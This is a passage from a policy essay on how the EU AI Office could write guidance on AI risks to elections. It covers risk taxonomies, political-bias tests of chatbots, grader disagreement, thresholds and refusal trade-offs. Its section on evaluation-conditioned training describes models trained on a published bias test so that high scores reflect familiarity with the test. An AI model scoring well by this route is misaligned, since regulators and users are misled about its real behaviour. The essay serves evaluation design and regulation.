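*Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy of AI's risks to democracy, called AIRD, and a matching taxonomy of its benefits. An analyst identifies the setting and the people affected, labels the main risk and any secondary ones, links them to an EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and names a response and someone to carry it out. Electoral misinformation is one of two worked examples. The list of benefits is a useful reminder of what people would lose through a refusal. But classifying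 a problem under "accountability" gives a provider little more guidance than Article 55 does. Mentxaka and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework empirically, and that linking a risk to a remedy doesn't show that the remedy works.

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) is much more ambitious. It sets out seven categories of risk, from the exclusion of communities to "systemic democratic fragility", and an Incident Severity Score that combines the judgements of different groups. Two years into the plan, the score would become compulsory for automated political adverts, synthetic news and chatbots aimed at voters, and committees could order changes or a shutdown. Coverage would then widen until the sixth year.

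The score is based on people's ratings, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that its weighting assumes rational behaviour and may overlook strategic manipulation. This is a serious weakness during an election, when each party has a reason to rate every incident that hurts it as severe. Sahoo and Chhawacharia also accept that the erosion of civic trust may be hard to quantify, and they leave checking the score against documented failures to future work.

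Hugging Face criticised the third draft of the Code for discouraging developers from sharing evaluations and research data. It also suggested moving manipulation, weapons and loss of control to the optional list until the Code's next review. The final text recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but only in a recital, as Zacherl's edition shows.

| Proposal | Protected interest | Path to harm | Measurement | Threshold | Checkable measure |
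|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Partnership for Democracy | Clear for elections, vague for trust | Concrete threats, few intermediate steps | None | None | Some, such as watermarks |
| Mentxaka and colleagues | Five broad principles | Labels without evidence of causes | None | None | Names who should act |
| Sahoo and Chhawacharia | Seven broad categories | Described by category | A score that nobody has validated | For committees to apply and recalibrate each year | Changes or shutdown by order |
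| Hugging Face | Left to others | Must rest on evidence | Shared tests | None | Published test results |

None of the four settles how much risk is acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) suggests a way to make progress without an agreed figure. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If one company stopped testing persuasion after 200 volunteers and another after 5,000, the AI Office could at least ask the first company why.

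### Measuring even-handedness

Providers' public tests are most developed for political slant. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair covering opposing sides. For example, one request asked for an argument in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and the other for an argument in favour of Republican policy. A second model graded whether both answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

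Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. The comparison is not quite fair because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with the standing instructions from their makers' products, which for Claude included directions on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, so part of the gap may come from the products rather than the models. A duty on model providers would need to separate the two.

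OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

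OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in 200 responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 2% of political responses showed signs of bias. A regulator should ask for the rate among political responses.

The two tests define fairness differently. Anthropic compares two answers, so a model that argues passionately for whichever side the user names can do well. OpenAI compares each answer with its own written standard, and even the example answers it prepared don't score a perfect zero. Both companies concentrated on American politics. OpenAI left out web search, though many voters now get answers that way, and Anthropic tested only single replies. Anthropic's newer models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, scored 95% and 96% in April 2026, so this test may be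 of little further use for evaluating them.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond the United States. The researchers had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, producing some 74,000 passages. For each combination, a model argued for a position, argued against it, and then wrote neutrally. The researchers measured where the neutral text fell between the model's own two arguments. If a model's "neutral" article on immigration is close to its case for immigration in Greek but close to its case against in Korean, its midpoint differs between the two languages.

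The language of the request explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. No language leaned one way on every topic, so a provider can't correct the problem with a single adjustment per language. But systematic differences made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from within each combination, mainly from how the researchers worded the request. The researchers translated each phrase only once, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from their translations.

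Another model then graded pairs of opposing arguments, as in Anthropic's evaluation. It judged 14.5% of the pairs uneven, most often those on gender, immigration and climate change. Three graders from different developers passed between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs. If the law required a 90% pass rate, the choice of grader would decide whether these models were legal. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* similarly warns that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but never did what the user had asked. Human graders are not a firm reference either, since they agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise for Anthropic.

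Better graders would not settle what counts as neutral. Suppose twelve parties stand in an election and a voter asks a model to summarise their housing policies. The model could give each party equal space, space in proportion to its support, or more space if it has published costed plans. Each option is defensible, but each helps some parties. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true neutrality is unattainable for both theoretical and technical reasons, and describes eight ways to approximate it at the level of the single output, the system and the wider ecosystem.

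Guidance should specify one kind of equal treatment rather than demand neutrality. For instance, it could require a provider to show that its model's refusal rate changes by no more than 3 percentage points when a tester swaps the names of two political parties in the prompts. A model could pass this test and still be slanted in other ways, but two testers checking the same model would get roughly the same result.

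### How a good test goes wrong

A published test soon becomes training material. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of requests from the categories and task types in Anthropic's published set, trained a model on them, and assessed the result with Anthropic's method. This was a legitimate attempt to make the model more even-handed, and OpenAI also built its evaluation to train models as well as test them. But a high score after such training shows mainly that the model handles requests of that type. A regulator could publish the method and keep the current questions private, then release them after each election so that researchers can check the work. This would partly meet Hugging Face's wish for open tests, and small developers could still practise on past questions.

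A threshold should also take into account how well people do without AI. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 3% of questions about voting, and people who use an ordinary search engine end up with the wrong answer 5% of the time. A threshold of 1% would rule out the chatbot and push voters to the worse source. Before anyone sets a threshold, a few hundred volunteers should try to answer the same questions without AI.

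If developers compare each new model with its rivals, and it may be slightly more capable than the last one on the market, small increases can add up while every provider complies. Ten releases that each add 2 percentage points would together add 20. The baseline should therefore stay fixed for several years.

The easiest way to avoid errors is to refuse to answer. If 100,000 people ask about voting and 2% get a harmful answer, 2,000 people are misled. If the provider blocks the subject instead, the other 98,000 lose a good answer. If only 5% of them give up looking, 4,900 people go without one, more than twice as many as the chatbot would have misled. This is why the first case needs a minimum rate of useful answers as well as a limit on harmful ones, and why Anthropic's 300 legitimate requests matter as much as its 300 harmful ones.

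An average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups of voters. A provider that asks 900 questions in German with 1% errors and 100 in Maltese with 10% errors can report an overall rate of 1.9%. In the American test of six chatbots, answers in Spanish were much less often accurate and complete than answers in English. Each language therefore needs its own pass mark, and Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that audits of political slant also have to examine each topic separately. Testing 14 topics in the 24 official EU languages would mean 336 combinations, not counting other languages that voters speak, such as Russian in Latvia.

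### Who should write it, and how it would change

The AI Office is the obvious body to write most of this guidance. It may issue guidance to clarify concepts in the Code, and signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter accordingly. The European Commission has also published an interpretive report, dated 28 October 2026, on Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The report combines legal analysis, good practice from other safety-critical industries and a detailed checklist. The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable report on identifying risks or on manipulation, though the format would suit both.

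More guidance may come from the AI Office's contractors. The team it chose for sociotechnical risks is led by the Technopolis Group, a research consultancy that helped the Office prepare the first Code. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. The team will develop a way to model these risks, tailored evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit. This work could easily include a test of voting information. Testing methods in general are still unsettled, and in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for input on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk.

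Standards bodies would be good at settling necessary routine details, such as how many questions to ask, how often to repeat them and how to check a grader. A harmonised standard would also give providers the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. But engineers on a standards committee have no mandate to decide how many misinformed voters a country should tolerate. Representation is also a problem. The European Partnership for Democracy reports that civil society made up only 11% of the participants in drafting the Code, while nearly half came from industry, and standards committees require even more unpaid time.

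Only election authorities can supply the correct answers for the first case. They could publish deadlines and rules in a machine-readable file, in every language they serve, and update it the same day a court changes something. They shouldn't grade chatbots on political slant, because in countries where a ministry runs the elections, the government would be judging how fairly chatbots describe it.

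Courts can settle whether Article 55 covers models that give wrong polling dates, but they will not write tests. Their past judgments are the best source of clear cases about officials and the law. Setting the thresholds is a political decision. The Commission could propose them after a public consultation, giving its reasons and a baseline, so that the European Parliament and national parliaments can object before an election.

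Revising the Code will be slower. The European Commission says the AI Office will review it at least every two years, so a review is due by summer 2027 if the period runs from publication. No review seems to be under way yet. The European Partnership for Democracy wants that review to strengthen the protection of elections. The chairs of the safety chapter also asked for regular updates, with emergency changes in very rare cases. After any update, the Commission has to invite the signatories to sign again, and they may withdraw at any time, so adding a compulsory category on elections could lead some signatories to leave.

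Guidance avoids that problem because it needs no new signatures, although it can't add a fifth specified risk. It could also follow the electoral calendar. The AI Office might set the questions and thresholds three months before a national vote, keep them unchanged until the votes are counted, and then publish the questions along with what the providers got wrong. France elects a president in the spring of 2027, so work for that election would have to start now.
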